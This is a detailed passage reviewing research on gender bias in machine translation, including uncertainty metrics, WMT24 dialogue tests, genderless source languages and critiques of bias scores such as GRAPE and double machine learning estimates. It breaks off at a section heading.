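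Gender entropy is zero when all the samples agree, whichever gender they agree on. In Ukrainian, OPUS-MT made the mechanic masculine in every sample with "they", and the version with reduced bias made the same mechanic feminine. The entropy of the noun's gender is the same in both cases, so researchers also need to report the masculine share.

It can also miss gender in the rest of the sentence. In one Russian example about a courier, the noun was always masculine, but the verb "thanked" was sometimes feminine, and the gender entropy was zero. Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore preferred a measure that compares whole translations:

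surprisal(y) = −log(average similarity of y to all the samples)

The similarities come from embeddings of whole translations instead of single words. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the samples, and it was 0.65 for the courier sentence. As a check, the researchers compared the surprisal of correct and incorrect translations for 12 combinations of system and language. Gender accuracy tended to be higher when the correct translation had relatively lower surprisal (a rank correlation of −0.78).

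By this measure, the original OPUS-MT and M2M-100 were more uncertain about ambiguous sentences than determined ones in Ukrainian and Russian, as they should be. In Spanish and French they were less uncertain about the ambiguous ones, although their translations into those languages were better overall.

The whole-translation measure also picks up differences that have nothing to do with gender. When the English sentence referred to the mechanic as "he", OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns in both French and Ukrainian, but the whole-translation entropy was 0.00 in French and 2.41 in Ukrainian. The Ukrainian translations must have varied in some other way. Comparing versions of the same sentence that differ only in the pronoun removes much of this variation, but changing "she" to "they" can also affect the verb or lead the system to treat the pronoun as plural. The two measures work best together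 because gender entropy is easier to interpret and the whole-translation measure is more sensitive.

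## What did the controlled dialogue tests find?

Dawkins and colleagues tested 50 combinations of system and language in 2024, with 16 in Spanish, 20 in Czech and 14 in Icelandic. The systems included dedicated translation systems, such as ONLINE-W, and general language models, such as Claude 3.5 and GPT-4. The conference organisers ran the language models themselves, with three examples in the prompt (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, 2024). The results describe the 2024 versions. The English-to-Czech list in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had GPT-4.1 and CUNI-MH-v2 instead. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below exclude gender-neutral translations.

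### Manner of speaking

In the first experiment, a narrator of unknown gender speaks "suavely", "gently" or with no adverb. The table shows the share of Czech adjectives that were masculine for the four most affected systems and four that showed little change.

| System | No adverb | Masculine adverb | Feminine adverb | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUNI-MH | 30% | 62% | 5% | 57 |
| ONLINE-W | 41% | 61% | 12% | 50 |
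| CommandR-plus | 66% | 88% | 45% | 43 |
| Aya23 | 63% | 81% | 39% | 42 |
| ONLINE-B | 91% | 91% | 89% | 2 |
| ONLINE-A | 2% | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| ONLINE-G | 96% | 96% | 97% | −1 |
| NVIDIA-NeMo | 69% | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Strong defaults may explain the small effects for the three online systems, but not for NVIDIA-NeMo, whose masculine rate of 69% could have risen or fallen substantially.

Dawkins and colleagues report that most systems had an effect of more than 10 points. This was the case for 28 of the 50 combinations of system and language: 14 of 20 in Czech and 8 of 14 in Icelandic, but only 6 of 16 in Spanish.

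The two most affected Czech systems responded to different adverbs. The 2025 paper by Dawkins and colleagues shows this more clearly, giving shares for all 130 adjectives with neutral translations included. CUNI-MH's feminine share was 76% with no adverb and 75% with a feminine one, but fell to 32% with a masculine one. ONLINE-W's feminine share was 37% both with no adverb and with a masculine one, but rose to 72% with a feminine one. CUNI-MH already treated the narrator as a woman, so only masculine adverbs such as "suavely" could change its choice. The 2024 baseline of 30% masculine for CUNI-MH suggests that both kinds of adverb mattered, but it comes from a smaller balanced subset of the 130 sentences.

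### Characters of unknown gender

The second experiment replaces the adverbs with descriptions such as "pretty nurse" and "strong doctor", and leaves the gender of the person described open. In Spanish, Claude 3.5 used the masculine for 100% of the adjectives about characters with a male stereotype and 61% of those about characters with a female one. The corresponding figures for CommandR-plus were 99% and 60%. The largest effect was in Czech, where the figures for CUNI-MH were 82% and 35%. Claude 3.5 had the largest effect in Icelandic, with 99% and 57%. The effect exceeded 10 percentage points in 33 of the 50 combinations, slightly more than in the adverb experiment.

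A description like "pretty nurse" usually weakened the masculine default without reversing it. Adjectives describing characters with a female stereotype, such as nurses and secretaries, were mostly feminine in only three combinations of system and language: CUNI-MH and IKUN-C in Czech, and IKUN in Icelandic. In all the others, they were mostly masculine.

A system's response to one cue does not reliably predict its response to another. In Spanish, ONLINE-W had an effect of 42 points for adverbs and 12 for characters, while GPT-4 had an effect of 2 points for adverbs and 27 for characters. A single "stereotype score" for either system would depend mostly on which cue the researcher chose.

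### When the stated gender contradicts the stereotype

The next table shows accuracy for characters whose gender the text states. "Match" means the pro-stereotypical cases, and "contradict" means the anti-stereotypical ones.

| System | Spanish, match | Spanish, contradict | Czech, match | Czech, contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONLINE-W | 98.5% | 41.4% | 100% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 52.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
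| Aya23 | 100% | 65.5% | 98.5% | 54.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 74.3% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Llama3-70B | 100% | 86.3% | 100% | 64.0% |
| CommandR-plus | 100% | 95.0% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| ONLINE-B | 98.0% | 99.6% | 100% | 99.7% |

In Spanish, ONLINE-W was wrong more often than right when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, even though "he" or "she" came immediately after the quotation in the English. In Czech, the same service lost about one point. One possible reason is that the Czech past tense is gendered. "She said" has to become "řekla", while Spanish "dijo" is the same for men and women. Having to choose a form of "said" may help a system keep track of who is speaking. But this can't be a general rule, because Llama3-70B and Aya23 did worse in Czech than in Spanish.

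The gaps were mostly smaller in Icelandic. GPT-4 lost 9 points, and Llama3-70B lost the most, at 13 points. Aya23 was more accurate when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype (77%) than when it matched (63%). That probably has little to do with stereotypes, since Aya23 doesn't officially support Icelandic and ranked near the bottom for Icelandic quality.

The accuracy figures do not separate men from women, but the 2025 paper makes a rough estimate possible. In these Spanish scenes, 71% of GPT-4's gendered adjectives were masculine, compared with the roughly half expected if it had made as many errors on men as on women. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means that GPT-4 was right for about 95% of the men with a female-stereotyped description and only about 11% of the women with a male-stereotyped one, such as a tough engineer. For ONLINE-W, the same calculation gives about 65% of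 the men and 17% of the women. The two papers use slightly different sets of adjectives, so these numbers could be off by several points. GPT-4's errors are consistent with a masculine default and a stereotype together outweighing the pronoun. ONLINE-W also made many errors on men, which a masculine default cannot explain.

Systems that followed stereotypes when gender was ambiguous did not necessarily make errors when the text determined it. CUNI-MH had the largest character effect in ambiguous scenes, 46 points in Czech, but lost only half a point when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype. In Spanish, the effect fell from 39 points to 5 for CommandR-plus and from 30 to 2 for Unbabel-Tower70B. These systems used stereotypes to guess an unstated gender, but hardly at all when the text specified it. ONLINE-W showed the opposite pattern in Spanish, with an effect of 12 points in ambiguous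 scenes and 57 in determined ones, so testing only ambiguous scenes would have badly underestimated the problem.

Dawkins and colleagues conclude that about half of the systems are not robust to stereotypes when the gender is stated. That share depends on the threshold, since the loss was more than 10 points in 17 of the 50 combinations and more than 5 points in 23. The 5-point threshold is lenient for such a small test. There are only 176 anti-stereotypical adjectives, and fewer once neutral translations are excluded, so 5 points in Spanish is five or six adjectives.

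### Robust systems that may have missed the description

ONLINE-B's apparent fairness in the last table may only mean that it did not use the stereotypical description. If it translates one sentence at a time, it never connects the speaker with the "pretty nurse", so the stereotype cannot affect its translation.

The conversations without stereotypes can help show whether a system uses context from other sentences. In some of them, one speaker is a man or woman and the other is "I". Half of the adjectives with a known gender are next to "he said" or "she said". The other half are in sentences such as "No, you're patient," I replied, where the listener's gender has to come from another sentence. A system that reads one sentence at a time should get the first half right and guess the second. Men and women are equally common, so half of its guesses will be right even if it always chooses the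 same gender, and its total accuracy will be about 75%.

Thirteen combinations of system and language scored between 72% and 77%: ONLINE-A, ONLINE-B, ONLINE-G and TranssionMT in both Spanish and Czech; CUNI-GA and CUNI-Transformer in Czech; and AMI, ONLINE-B and TranssionMT in Icelandic. In the character scenes, all thirteen had a difference of about 2 points or less between pronouns that matched the stereotype and pronouns that contradicted it. ONLINE-B and TranssionMT have nearly identical figures in Spanish and Icelandic and may share a model, so the thirteen cases are not all independent. Even so, the pattern is hard to explain if these systems processed the descriptions but avoided being influenced by them.

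GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and CommandR-plus scored about 99% on the same Spanish conversations, so they clearly used the surrounding sentences. Of the three, only CommandR-plus then stayed accurate despite the stereotypes, which makes its 95% more impressive than ONLINE-B's 99.6%. Of the 37 combinations left after excluding the thirteen, 17 lost more than 10 points, close to the "half" that Dawkins and colleagues report.

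Friðriksdóttir tested the same year's English-to-Icelandic systems and also found that language models and lightweight systems differed greatly in how they used context for gender agreement. Using context better improves a translation in most respects, but it also exposes the system to any stereotypes in the context. GPT-4 came second of 23 systems in the automatic quality ranking for Spanish, and ONLINE-G came 17th.

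### Descriptions compared with the adjective itself

Dawkins and colleagues also used logistic regression to compare the effect of the character with that of the adjective's gender associations. The table gives coefficients for six of the nine regressions, in log-odds of a feminine form. The character column shows the effect of changing from a male-stereotyped character to a female-stereotyped one. The next column shows the effect of the same change in the quotation's adjective, so the two can be compared directly.

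| System and language | Character | Adjective's stereotype | Negative adjective | Appearance adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, Spanish | 6.59 | −0.02 | −0.56 | 0.01 |
| CommandR-plus, Spanish | 3.56 | −0.58 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| ONLINE-W, Czech | 2.20 | 1.02 | −0.64 | 1.34 |
| CUNI-MH, Czech | 1.66 | 2.11 | −0.43 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4, Icelandic | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| IKUN, Icelandic | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

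Dawkins and colleagues conclude that the character matters much more than the adjective, which is true for most of these systems. But in CUNI-MH's Czech translations, the adjective's stereotype mattered slightly more than the character, and in IKUN's Icelandic translations both sentiment and adjective type did. The regressions cover only the three systems in each language with the largest character effects, which biases the comparison towards the character. Adjectives may matter more in systems that respond weakly to descriptions.

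The paper makes a more modest claim about adverbs, that their influence is "comparable or stronger". In the same full-step comparison, the adverb had a larger effect than the adjective's stereotype in five of nine regressions, including all three in Czech. The adjective had the larger effect in all three Icelandic regressions. For GPT-4, for example, changing from a masculine to a feminine adverb added 1.29 to the log-odds, while the same change in the adjective added 2.26.

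### Two speakers and no stereotypes

Some conversations contained no occupations or stereotyped adverbs. When one speaker in these conversations was a man or woman and the other was "I", many systems based the narrator's gender partly on the other speaker's. Some favored the opposite gender, and others favored the same one. The table gives the share of adjectives about the narrator that were masculine.

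| System and language | Other speaker is a man | Other speaker is a woman | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandR-plus, Czech | 34% | 86% | −52 |
| GPT-4, Czech | 50% | 97% | −46 |
| Claude 3.5, Spanish | 58% | 93% | −35 |
| CommandR-plus, Spanish | 24% | 57% | −34 |
| IKUN, Spanish | 74% | 27% | +47 |
| NVIDIA-NeMo, Czech | 97% | 36% | +61 |

A negative difference means that the system tended to assume opposite genders. The paper's summary of the most affected systems uses this convention, which follows from the subtraction. The caption to the full Spanish results reverses it, describing a strongly positive difference as the sign of an opposite-gender tendency. The numbers in the two tables agree, so only the caption is wrong. Another caption presents three Icelandic regressions as the strongest cases of an opposite-gender tendency, but their coefficients and percentages both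 indicate a same-gender tendency.

The difference exceeded 10 points towards opposite genders in 13 combinations and towards the same gender in 20. Claude 3.5 leaned towards opposite genders in all three languages, while IKUN leaned towards the same gender in all three. For other systems, the direction varied by language. Unbabel-Tower70B, for example, leaned towards the same gender in Spanish and Icelandic but towards opposite genders in Czech.

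The assumption of opposite genders also appears in a separate test of romantic couples. In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) used templates to create sentences such as "The lawyer kissed her wife" in Spanish, French and Italian, then had three commercial services translate them into English. Amazon Translate was the most accurate on same-gender couples, but it chose the right pronoun for only 51% of them, compared with 100% of different-gender couples. "Husband" and "wife" caused many more errors than "fiancé".

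A system might well associate the exchange in the dialogue suite with flirting, because one person smiles, comments on the other's qualities and gets a laugh in return, although nobody is described as part of a couple. Replacing "smiled" and "laughed back" with neutral verbs would test this. An association with flirting would not explain why some systems assume that both people have the same gender.

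### Word order and consistency

The speaker-pair assumption also caused errors when the text stated both genders. CommandR-plus got 99% of the Spanish adjectives right when the speakers were a man and a woman, and 80% when they had the same gender. ONLINE-G did better when the speakers had the same gender, getting 83% right compared with 62% for a man and a woman.

Dawkins and colleagues trace these errors partly to word order. In "I think you're patient," he said, the listener's gender is revealed only in the next sentence, so a system that doesn't use that sentence has only the speaker's gender as a clue. Their regressions for the Spanish and Czech systems with the strongest opposite-gender tendency support this. An adjective was more likely to have the wrong gender if it came before the first mention of the person it described and, separately, if it described "you". In the Icelandic regressions,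 adjectives that came before the first mention were no more likely to have the wrong gender.

The second part of the explanation is consistency. A system that wrongly translates the listener as a woman in the first quotation may do so again when the same person says "No, I'm clever". Dawkins and colleagues observed such repeated errors and suggest consistency as a possible cause, but their regressions give it only mixed support. Each of the nine regressions has two coefficients for consistency, one for an earlier masculine adjective and one for an earlier feminine one. Of these 18 coefficients, six are significant in the expected direction, three are significant in the opposite direction, and nine are not significant. Llama3-70B in Spanish gives the clearest support.

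ONLINE-G and CUNI-GA, which seem to read one sentence at a time, average close to the 75% that a system would get by knowing the speaker's gender and guessing the listener's. ONLINE-G's 83% and 62% average about 73%, and CUNI-GA's Czech figures (60% for the same gender, 91% for opposite genders) average about 76%. For these systems, the listener's gender is effectively ambiguous even though the full text specifies it, and the preference only determines which guesses are right.

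Conversations between two people of the same gender may also be harder to translate, because "He laughed back" could refer to the first man again. In Spanish, IOL-Research, ONLINE-W and Unbabel-Tower70B all leaned towards the same gender when the narrator was "I". This should have made them more accurate on same-gender pairs, but all three were less accurate on those than on opposite-gender pairs. The ambiguous cases with "I" as narrator are therefore better evidence of a system's gender bias, since "I" and "he" cannot be confused in this way.

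### Could the speaker pairs distort the stereotype results?

Every character scene pairs opposite stereotypes, so a system's assumption about how the two speakers' genders relate could enlarge or shrink a character effect, but could not create one. Suppose a system always makes engineers men and, because it associates no gender with nurses, makes them men 80% of the time by default. The effect is 20 points. If the system also always makes one speaker a man and the other a woman, every nurse paired with an engineer becomes a woman, and the effect rises to 100 points. An assumption that both speakers have the same gender would shrink the effect instead. Now suppose a system associates no gender with either "nurse" or "engineer" but always makes the first speaker a man and the second a woman. Each character speaks first in half of the scenes, so nurses and engineers are men equally often and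 the effect is zero.

The published figures suggest some distortion of this kind. Systems with a stronger opposite-gender tendency tended to have larger character effects. The correlation was about 0.5 in Spanish and Icelandic and 0.2 in Czech. Claude 3.5 and CommandR-plus had the strongest opposite-gender tendencies and the largest character effects in Spanish, so their drops of 39 points may be partly due to the pairing.

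But the pairing cannot fully explain the stereotype effects. CUNI-MH had the largest character effect and almost no preference about pairs (a difference of 1 point). IKUN strongly favoured the same gender in Spanish, which should have reduced its character effect, but the effect was still 20 points. The adverb sentences have only one person, and stereotypes still shifted Claude's Spanish translations by 15 points and CommandR-plus's by 32.

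The errors on stated gender are even harder to attribute to the pairing. In Spanish, CommandR-plus had one of the strongest opposite-gender tendencies but lost only 5 points when the pronoun contradicted the stereotype, while ONLINE-W lost 57 points and leaned slightly towards the same gender.

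## What changes when the source language does not mark gender?

English makes it awkward to leave a person's gender open, as the dialogue suite's use of "they" shows. Turkish, Hungarian, Finnish and Basque avoid this difficulty because one pronoun covers both "he" and "she". For example, "O bir doktor" ("he or she is a doctor") is an ordinary Turkish sentence that doesn't specify gender. If the target language is English, scoring is also simple, because "doctor" has only one form and a program only has to look for "he" or "she".

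### Gender that hides in the source

A language without grammatical gender still has words that specify a person's gender. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb illustrate their method with the Hungarian sentence "ő egy ápolónő", which Google Translate turned into "she's a nurse". "She" is correct here, because "nő" means "woman" and an "ápolónő" is a female nurse. Farkas and Németh removed such job titles, including "színésznő" (actress), before running their own Hungarian test.

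Gendered job titles can easily get into a test by accident. Ciora, Iren and Alikhani, in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, note that earlier studies produced their Turkish sentences with a translation program, so the job titles depended on the program's output. Their own study instead took job titles from official Turkish and US lists and matched 1,617 occupations.

A word can also suggest a man without stating it. Linguists have found this for Turkish "insan" (human), so Ciora and colleagues tested whether mentioning a person changes the pronoun in the translation. They put 97 adjectives into "he/she is A" and "he/she is someone who is A". Of the sentences that had "she" in the first version, 74% switched to "he" in the second. The percentages imply only about 27 such sentences across four systems. About ten others switched from "he" to "she", so the number of feminine translations fell from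 about 27 to about 17.

Chinese nouns have no gender, and the words for "he" and "she" sound the same (tā), but writers use different characters for them. Prates and colleagues left the gender open by writing the pronoun in Latin letters, but people do not normally write Chinese this way.

### The first pronoun tests

In 2018, Prates and colleagues translated sentences about 1,019 US job titles from 12 languages into English with Google Translate. On average, 59% of the translations had a masculine pronoun, 12% a feminine one and 16% a neutral one, and the program found no pronoun in the rest. Women held 36% of the positions in the average occupation, so job statistics alone could not explain the result.

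The averages combine very different results across languages. The feminine share was 34% from Hungarian and Finnish, 3% from Turkish and zero from Japanese. Some of this variation may come from the templates. The Basque template has no pronoun, and only 6% of its translations had "he" or "she". The Japanese template uses "that person" instead of a pronoun.

*On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2019) covers Korean, which Prates and colleagues had left out. Its test sentences use 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions, excluding words about looks, wealth and status. Each occupation or description appears with an informal pronoun ("kyay") and a formal one ("ku salam"), and with and without a polite ending, for a total of 1,059 × 2 × 2 = 4,236 sentences.

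The choice of pronoun had a large effect. Google Translate used feminine forms in 20% of the informal sentences and in none of the formal ones, although the occupations and descriptions were the same. Cho and colleagues suggest that formal Korean texts are mostly about men. But "ku salam" literally means "the person", so mentioning a person could also be the cause, as in the Turkish test. The Japanese template has the same wording and also produced no feminine pronouns.

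Cho and colleagues scored each set of sentences with this formula, then averaged the scores of seven overlapping sets:

P = √(p_w × p_m + p_n)

Here p_w, p_m and p_n are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. The score is 1 if every translation is neutral and 0 if all are masculine or all are feminine. Google Translate scored 0.30, Naver Papago 0.25 and Kakao Translator 0.12.

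This score measures the balance between feminine and masculine translations, not stereotyping. Suppose that half of the jobs in a test have a female stereotype. A system that makes all of those feminine and the rest masculine scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, the same as a system that chooses between the two at random with equal probability. Cho and colleagues distinguish "volume bias", which is essentially a masculine default, from "social bias", which comes from stereotypes, and warn that more feminine translations can mean more stereotyping.

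The results for sentiment differ from those of the Icelandic study, where negative character words were more often feminine. In Korean, Google Translate used the feminine for 24% of positive descriptions and 14% of negative ones. Similarly, when Farkas and Németh added adjectives to job titles in Hungarian, the share of "she" fell from 21% with no adjective to 16% with "good" and 10% with "bad". Ciora and colleagues got the same order in Turkish. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because "a bad nurse" is a different kind of description from "I am weak", but a link between negative words and the feminine is clearly not universal.

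### What would an unbiased translator do?

When a source sentence does not indicate a person's gender, researchers need a standard for judging whether the translation is biased. Farkas and Németh define bias as an exaggeration of existing gender differences. They reject an even split between "he" and "she" as the standard because most jobs are not evenly split.

Even an ideal system cannot match those differences if it gives only one answer per job. Suppose that 60% of the workers in a job are women. The best single answer is "she", which misrepresents the 40% who are men. Farkas and Németh call this the optimal error, E_o. A system that answers "he" misrepresents 60%, which is its actual error, E_t. The bias score compares the two:

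B = (E_t − E_o) / E_o

In this case B is 20/40, or 0.5. In Hungary, 73% of statisticians are women, so "he" scores (73 − 27)/27 = 1.7, and "she" scores zero. The formula does not penalize a system for an error it could not have avoided. However, it gives huge scores to jobs done almost entirely by one gender, and a few such jobs can dominate an average. The highest score in the study was 173, which implies a job where about 99.4% of workers are the same gender.

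In April 2020, Farkas and Németh translated sentences about 742 occupations with Google Translate's document function, because the ordinary text box had started to offer both pronouns for single sentences. They compared the results with the 2011 Hungarian census, US labour statistics from the same year, and a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults. The survey covered 100 of the occupations, and 200 people rated each one on a scale from very masculine to very feminine.

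| Standard | Wrong pronoun | "He" when the standard requires "she" | "She" when the standard requires "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian census | 35% | 67% | 14% |
| US labour statistics | 44% | 73% | 22% |
| Hungarian survey | 20% | 50% | 4.5% |

By all three standards, the system was much more likely to get a "female" job wrong than a "male" one.

A masculine default could also explain why the translations matched the survey (20% wrong) better than Hungarian census data (30% wrong, apparently for the same 100 jobs). The error rates imply that respondents saw about 34 of the 100 jobs as feminine. Farkas and Németh tried to include equal numbers of male- and female-dominated jobs. If they succeeded, a system that always writes "he" would be wrong about 50 jobs by the census but only 34 by the survey, even if it had learned nothing about how Hungarians see these jobs.

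The choice of standard matters more than the formula. The table applies five possible standards to a Hungarian sentence about a statistician. The last column shows how often the pronoun would be wrong if the gender split among statisticians in real texts matched the census.

| Standard | Unbiased translation | Wrong about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Job statistics, one answer per job | always "she" | 27% |
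| Job statistics, in proportion | "she" 73% of the time | 39% |
| Public perception | whichever gender people associate with the job | 27% or 73% |
| Even choice | "she" 50% of the time | 50% |
| Neutral wording | "they", "one" or "the person" | 0% |

A system that always chose the majority gender for each job would make the fewest wrong guesses, and Farkas and Németh would give it a bias score of zero. But it would also have the largest possible stereotype effect, because the occupation alone would decide the gender. Male statisticians, for example, would never appear in its translations. Cho and colleagues prefer neutral wording or an even choice between genders. They argue that the sentence does not indicate the gender, so the system should avoid "a hasty guess".

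Neutral wording never gets the gender wrong, but it can be hard to make it sound natural. *Translate With Care* is a set of 3,950 sentences in six genderless languages, and its reference translations use "one" when the gender is open. In one of them, a king and a queen have different religions, and the next sentence calls "one" of them helpful and kind. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right in 36% of all cases and 89% of those where logic settles the pronoun. Such cases make up 40% of the set, so it must have been right in only about 1% of the others. An older model, mBART-50, reached 88% on the test portion after training on similar sentences. Part of its success must come from learning to write "one". Its general translation quality fell slightly after the training.

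A translator can also leave the choice of gender open. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) proposes giving users feminine, masculine and neutral versions, though someone still has to pick one, as with GPT-4o's lists of alternatives.

### Basque translations and local job statistics

Murillo and colleagues chose job statistics as the standard for WinoMTeus, their Basque version of WinoMT. They translated the English sentences with GPT-4o, corrected the translations by hand and adapted details such as currencies and emergency numbers. Many sentences had differed only in "he" or "she" and became identical in Basque, so removing the duplicates left 1,827. They translated these into Spanish and French and compared the gender of each occupation with July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service.

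Every system favoured the masculine. For individual occupations, Murillo and colleagues used a score called GRAPE, which compares the share of masculine translations with the share of men in the job:

GRAPE-M = (masculine share of translations / male share of workers) − 1

A score of zero means that the two shares are equal, and 1 means that the masculine is twice as common as it should be. Housekeepers had the highest average score, 23.4 in Spanish. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so this corresponds to about 85% masculine translations. (The figures are approximate, since the score of 6.9 for cashiers is slightly above the maximum of 6.6 that the formula allows.)

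Like the Hungarian score, GRAPE depends heavily on how segregated a job is by gender. The five jobs with the highest scores are in the order of their share of women, from housekeepers (96.5%) to hairdressers (86.2%), and a system that always used the masculine would produce the same order. The same dependence limits the score for nurses, the only job that several systems consistently made feminine. Their feminine score of 0.18, which Murillo and colleagues describe as very weak, is the highest possible if 85% of nurses are women.

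Murillo and colleagues also measured how closely each system's share of feminine translations followed the real share of women across occupations. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for NLLB-200 and 0.07 for the smaller version of Llama 3.1. It rose from 0.22 for the larger Llama to 0.41 for Latxa, a version of the same model with extra training on Basque. A researcher has to choose a standard before calling this increase good or bad. It is an improvement if translations should reflect job statistics, but a harm if they should use masculine and feminine forms equally often, because gender now depends more on the job.

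### Putting gender back into Turkish

When the source language does not mark gender, it is easy to write test sentences that leave a person's gender ambiguous, but harder to write ones that determine it, because the designer cannot use a pronoun like "she". *Translate With Care* uses names instead. In one Indonesian sentence, Isabella likes sports, Ali likes music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, so the aspiring athlete must logically be Isabella.

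WinoTR, a Turkish version of WinoMT, adds the words "adam" (man) and "kadın" (woman) to mark gender. Deniz Albayrak introduced it in the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). In one pro-stereotypical sentence, the developer argued with the designer because "the man" did not like the design. Replacing "the man" with "the woman" makes the sentence anti-stereotypical, and a neutral version leaves out both words. WinoTR has 1,584 sentences of each kind, or 4,752 in total, covering 40 occupations.

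In mid-2025, Albayrak translated them into German and Spanish with DeepL, Google Translate and GPT-4o. The main measure, stereotype consistency, is the share of translations in which the occupation has the stereotypical gender. Without a cue, it was 62.9%.

Most of that figure probably comes from a masculine default. Female-stereotyped jobs were translated as feminine in only 17.3% of the neutral sentences, while lawyers, mechanics and doctors were translated as masculine in at least 99%. If all male-stereotyped jobs were translated like those three, the stereotype changed the feminine share by about 17 points. The same figures imply that about 55% of the translations involved male-stereotyped jobs, so a system that always chose the masculine would have a consistency of 55%.

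### What the causal estimates measure

Albayrak then estimated the effect of the gender cues with double machine learning. This method predicts both the result and the treatment (here, the cue) from background properties such as the job and the translation system, then estimates the treatment's effect from what the predictions leave unexplained. Stereotype consistency was 75.4% with pro-stereotypical cues and 50.7% with anti-stereotypical ones, a difference of 24.7 percentage points before adjustment and 24.5 after. The adjustment changed little because the test set is balanced by design.

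The effect of 0.245 measures how much the systems used the stated gender, although Albayrak presents it as evidence of gender bias. A perfect translator would follow every cue, so its translations would be 100% stereotype-consistent with pro-stereotypical cues and 0% with anti-stereotypical ones, giving an effect of 1.0. A system that ignored the cues would have an effect of zero. The problem is therefore that the systems' effect is so far below 1.0.

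The same data can also provide a measure of stereotyping. If P and A are the stereotype consistency with pro- and anti-stereotypical cues, the accuracy is P in the first case and 1 − A in the second. This gives two separate quantities:

- use of the cue = P − A
- stereotype gap in accuracy = P − (1 − A) = P + A − 1

| System | P | A | Use of the cue | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect translator | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 points |
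| Always follows the stereotype | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 100 points |
| DeepL | 79.0% | 55.0% | 24 points | 34 points |
| Google Translate | 77.0% | 49.7% | 27 points | 27 points |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 47.2% | 23 points | 17 points |

The three real systems used the cues about equally, but DeepL's stereotype gap was twice as large as GPT-4o's. The gaps are probably somewhat too high. If 55% of the translations involve male-stereotyped jobs, a system that always chose the masculine would have a gap of 10 points instead of zero.

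A second estimate compares sentences with a cue to sentences without one. Pro-stereotypical cues raised consistency by 12.5 points and anti-stereotypical cues lowered it by 12.2, so the combined effect is only 0.005, which is not significant. Albayrak concludes that explicit cues do too little to change the systems' existing associations, but the separate figures show that the cues had an effect. The combined estimate would give a similar result for a system that ignored every cue.

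The labels add further uncertainty. Only 16,331 of the 28,512 translations (57%) from three systems into two target languages have a usable gender label, largely because Turkish suffixes and word order make it hard to match words with their translations. The share is almost the same with and without a cue, which is reassuring, but Albayrak does not report it separately for pro- and anti-stereotypical cues. When every matching method failed, the program recorded the translation as masculine, and Albayrak does not say how often this happened. These default labels do not change with the cue, so they make the systems appear to use it less than they do.

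### Strong and weak cues in Chinese

The effect in WinoTR may also be weak because the gender cue, "the man", appears in a different clause from "developer", and a system has to infer that both refer to the same person. Xu, Mendes and Hsu, whose Chinese–Portuguese test set is in the same EAMT volume, compared cues of different strengths.

One test suite combines 45 occupations with 11 templates to make 495 Chinese sentences, which eight systems translated into European Portuguese in early 2026. Fifteen of the occupations are stereotypically male, 15 are stereotypically female and 15 are neither. Without a gender cue, 78% to 93% of translations were masculine, depending on the system. When the Chinese word for "male" or "female" came directly before the occupation, as in "male nurse", all eight systems got the gender right every time.

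Pronouns were less reliable. The table covers sentences of the form "I recently got acquainted with a nurse, and she is very meticulous". The last column shows how far the masculine share fell when "he" was replaced with "she", assuming every error was a form of the wrong gender.

| System | Correct with "he" | Correct with "she" | Change due to the pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 77.8% | 28.9% | 7 points |
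| DeepL | 88.9% | 24.4% | 13 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.7% | 62.2% | 49 points |
| Ministral 14B | 80.0% | 91.1% | 71 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 96 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.6% | 100% | 96 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.8% | 100% | 98 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.8% | 100% | 98 points |

Changing the pronoun had almost no net effect on Google Translate's output, a difference of three sentences out of 45. But the gender was always right when the pronoun was in the same clause as the job, as in "This nurse is very satisfied with her own work environment". When the pronoun was "he", Google Translate made ten of the 45 men feminine, which a masculine default cannot explain. Xu and colleagues do not report which jobs these were.

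When the pronoun comes first, some systems do better and others do worse. On "Because she demonstrates such meticulousness, everyone trusts this nurse so much", DeepL rose to 97.8%, but Llama fell to 28.9% and Ministral to 48.9%. The strongest language models stayed at or near 100%.

Xu and colleagues also ran a regression, with an adjustment for each occupation to account for repeated words. The odds of a correct translation were about half as high for male-stereotyped jobs as for neutral ones, while female-stereotyped and neutral jobs did not differ significantly. The regression combines sentences with "he" and "she", so these results do not measure the stereotype effect. A male stereotype should help with "he" and hurt with "she", and these effects can partly cancel out, much as the opposite cues did in WinoTR. Including an interaction between the stereotype and the stated gender would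 separate them.

### Translating into a genderless language

Stereotypes can also affect translation into a language that does not mark gender. Turkish has no common single word for "brother" or "sister", only "kardeş" (sibling), to which a speaker can add "male" or "female". Google Translate turned "My sister is a soccer player" into "my female sibling" but "My brother is a soccer player" into "my sibling". Each translation is acceptable, so the asymmetry is visible only when the two are compared.

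Ciora and colleagues tested 240 such sentences with four systems. The systems left out the gender of 48% of the men and 25% of the women. The women whose gender was left out were all nieces, for whom Turkish speakers rarely specify gender. The systems left out men's gender more often in sentences with a stereotypically masculine job, activity or description (52%) than in those with a feminine one (43%). A test that only counts "he" and "she" would miss this effect.

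### Stereotype lists that cross borders

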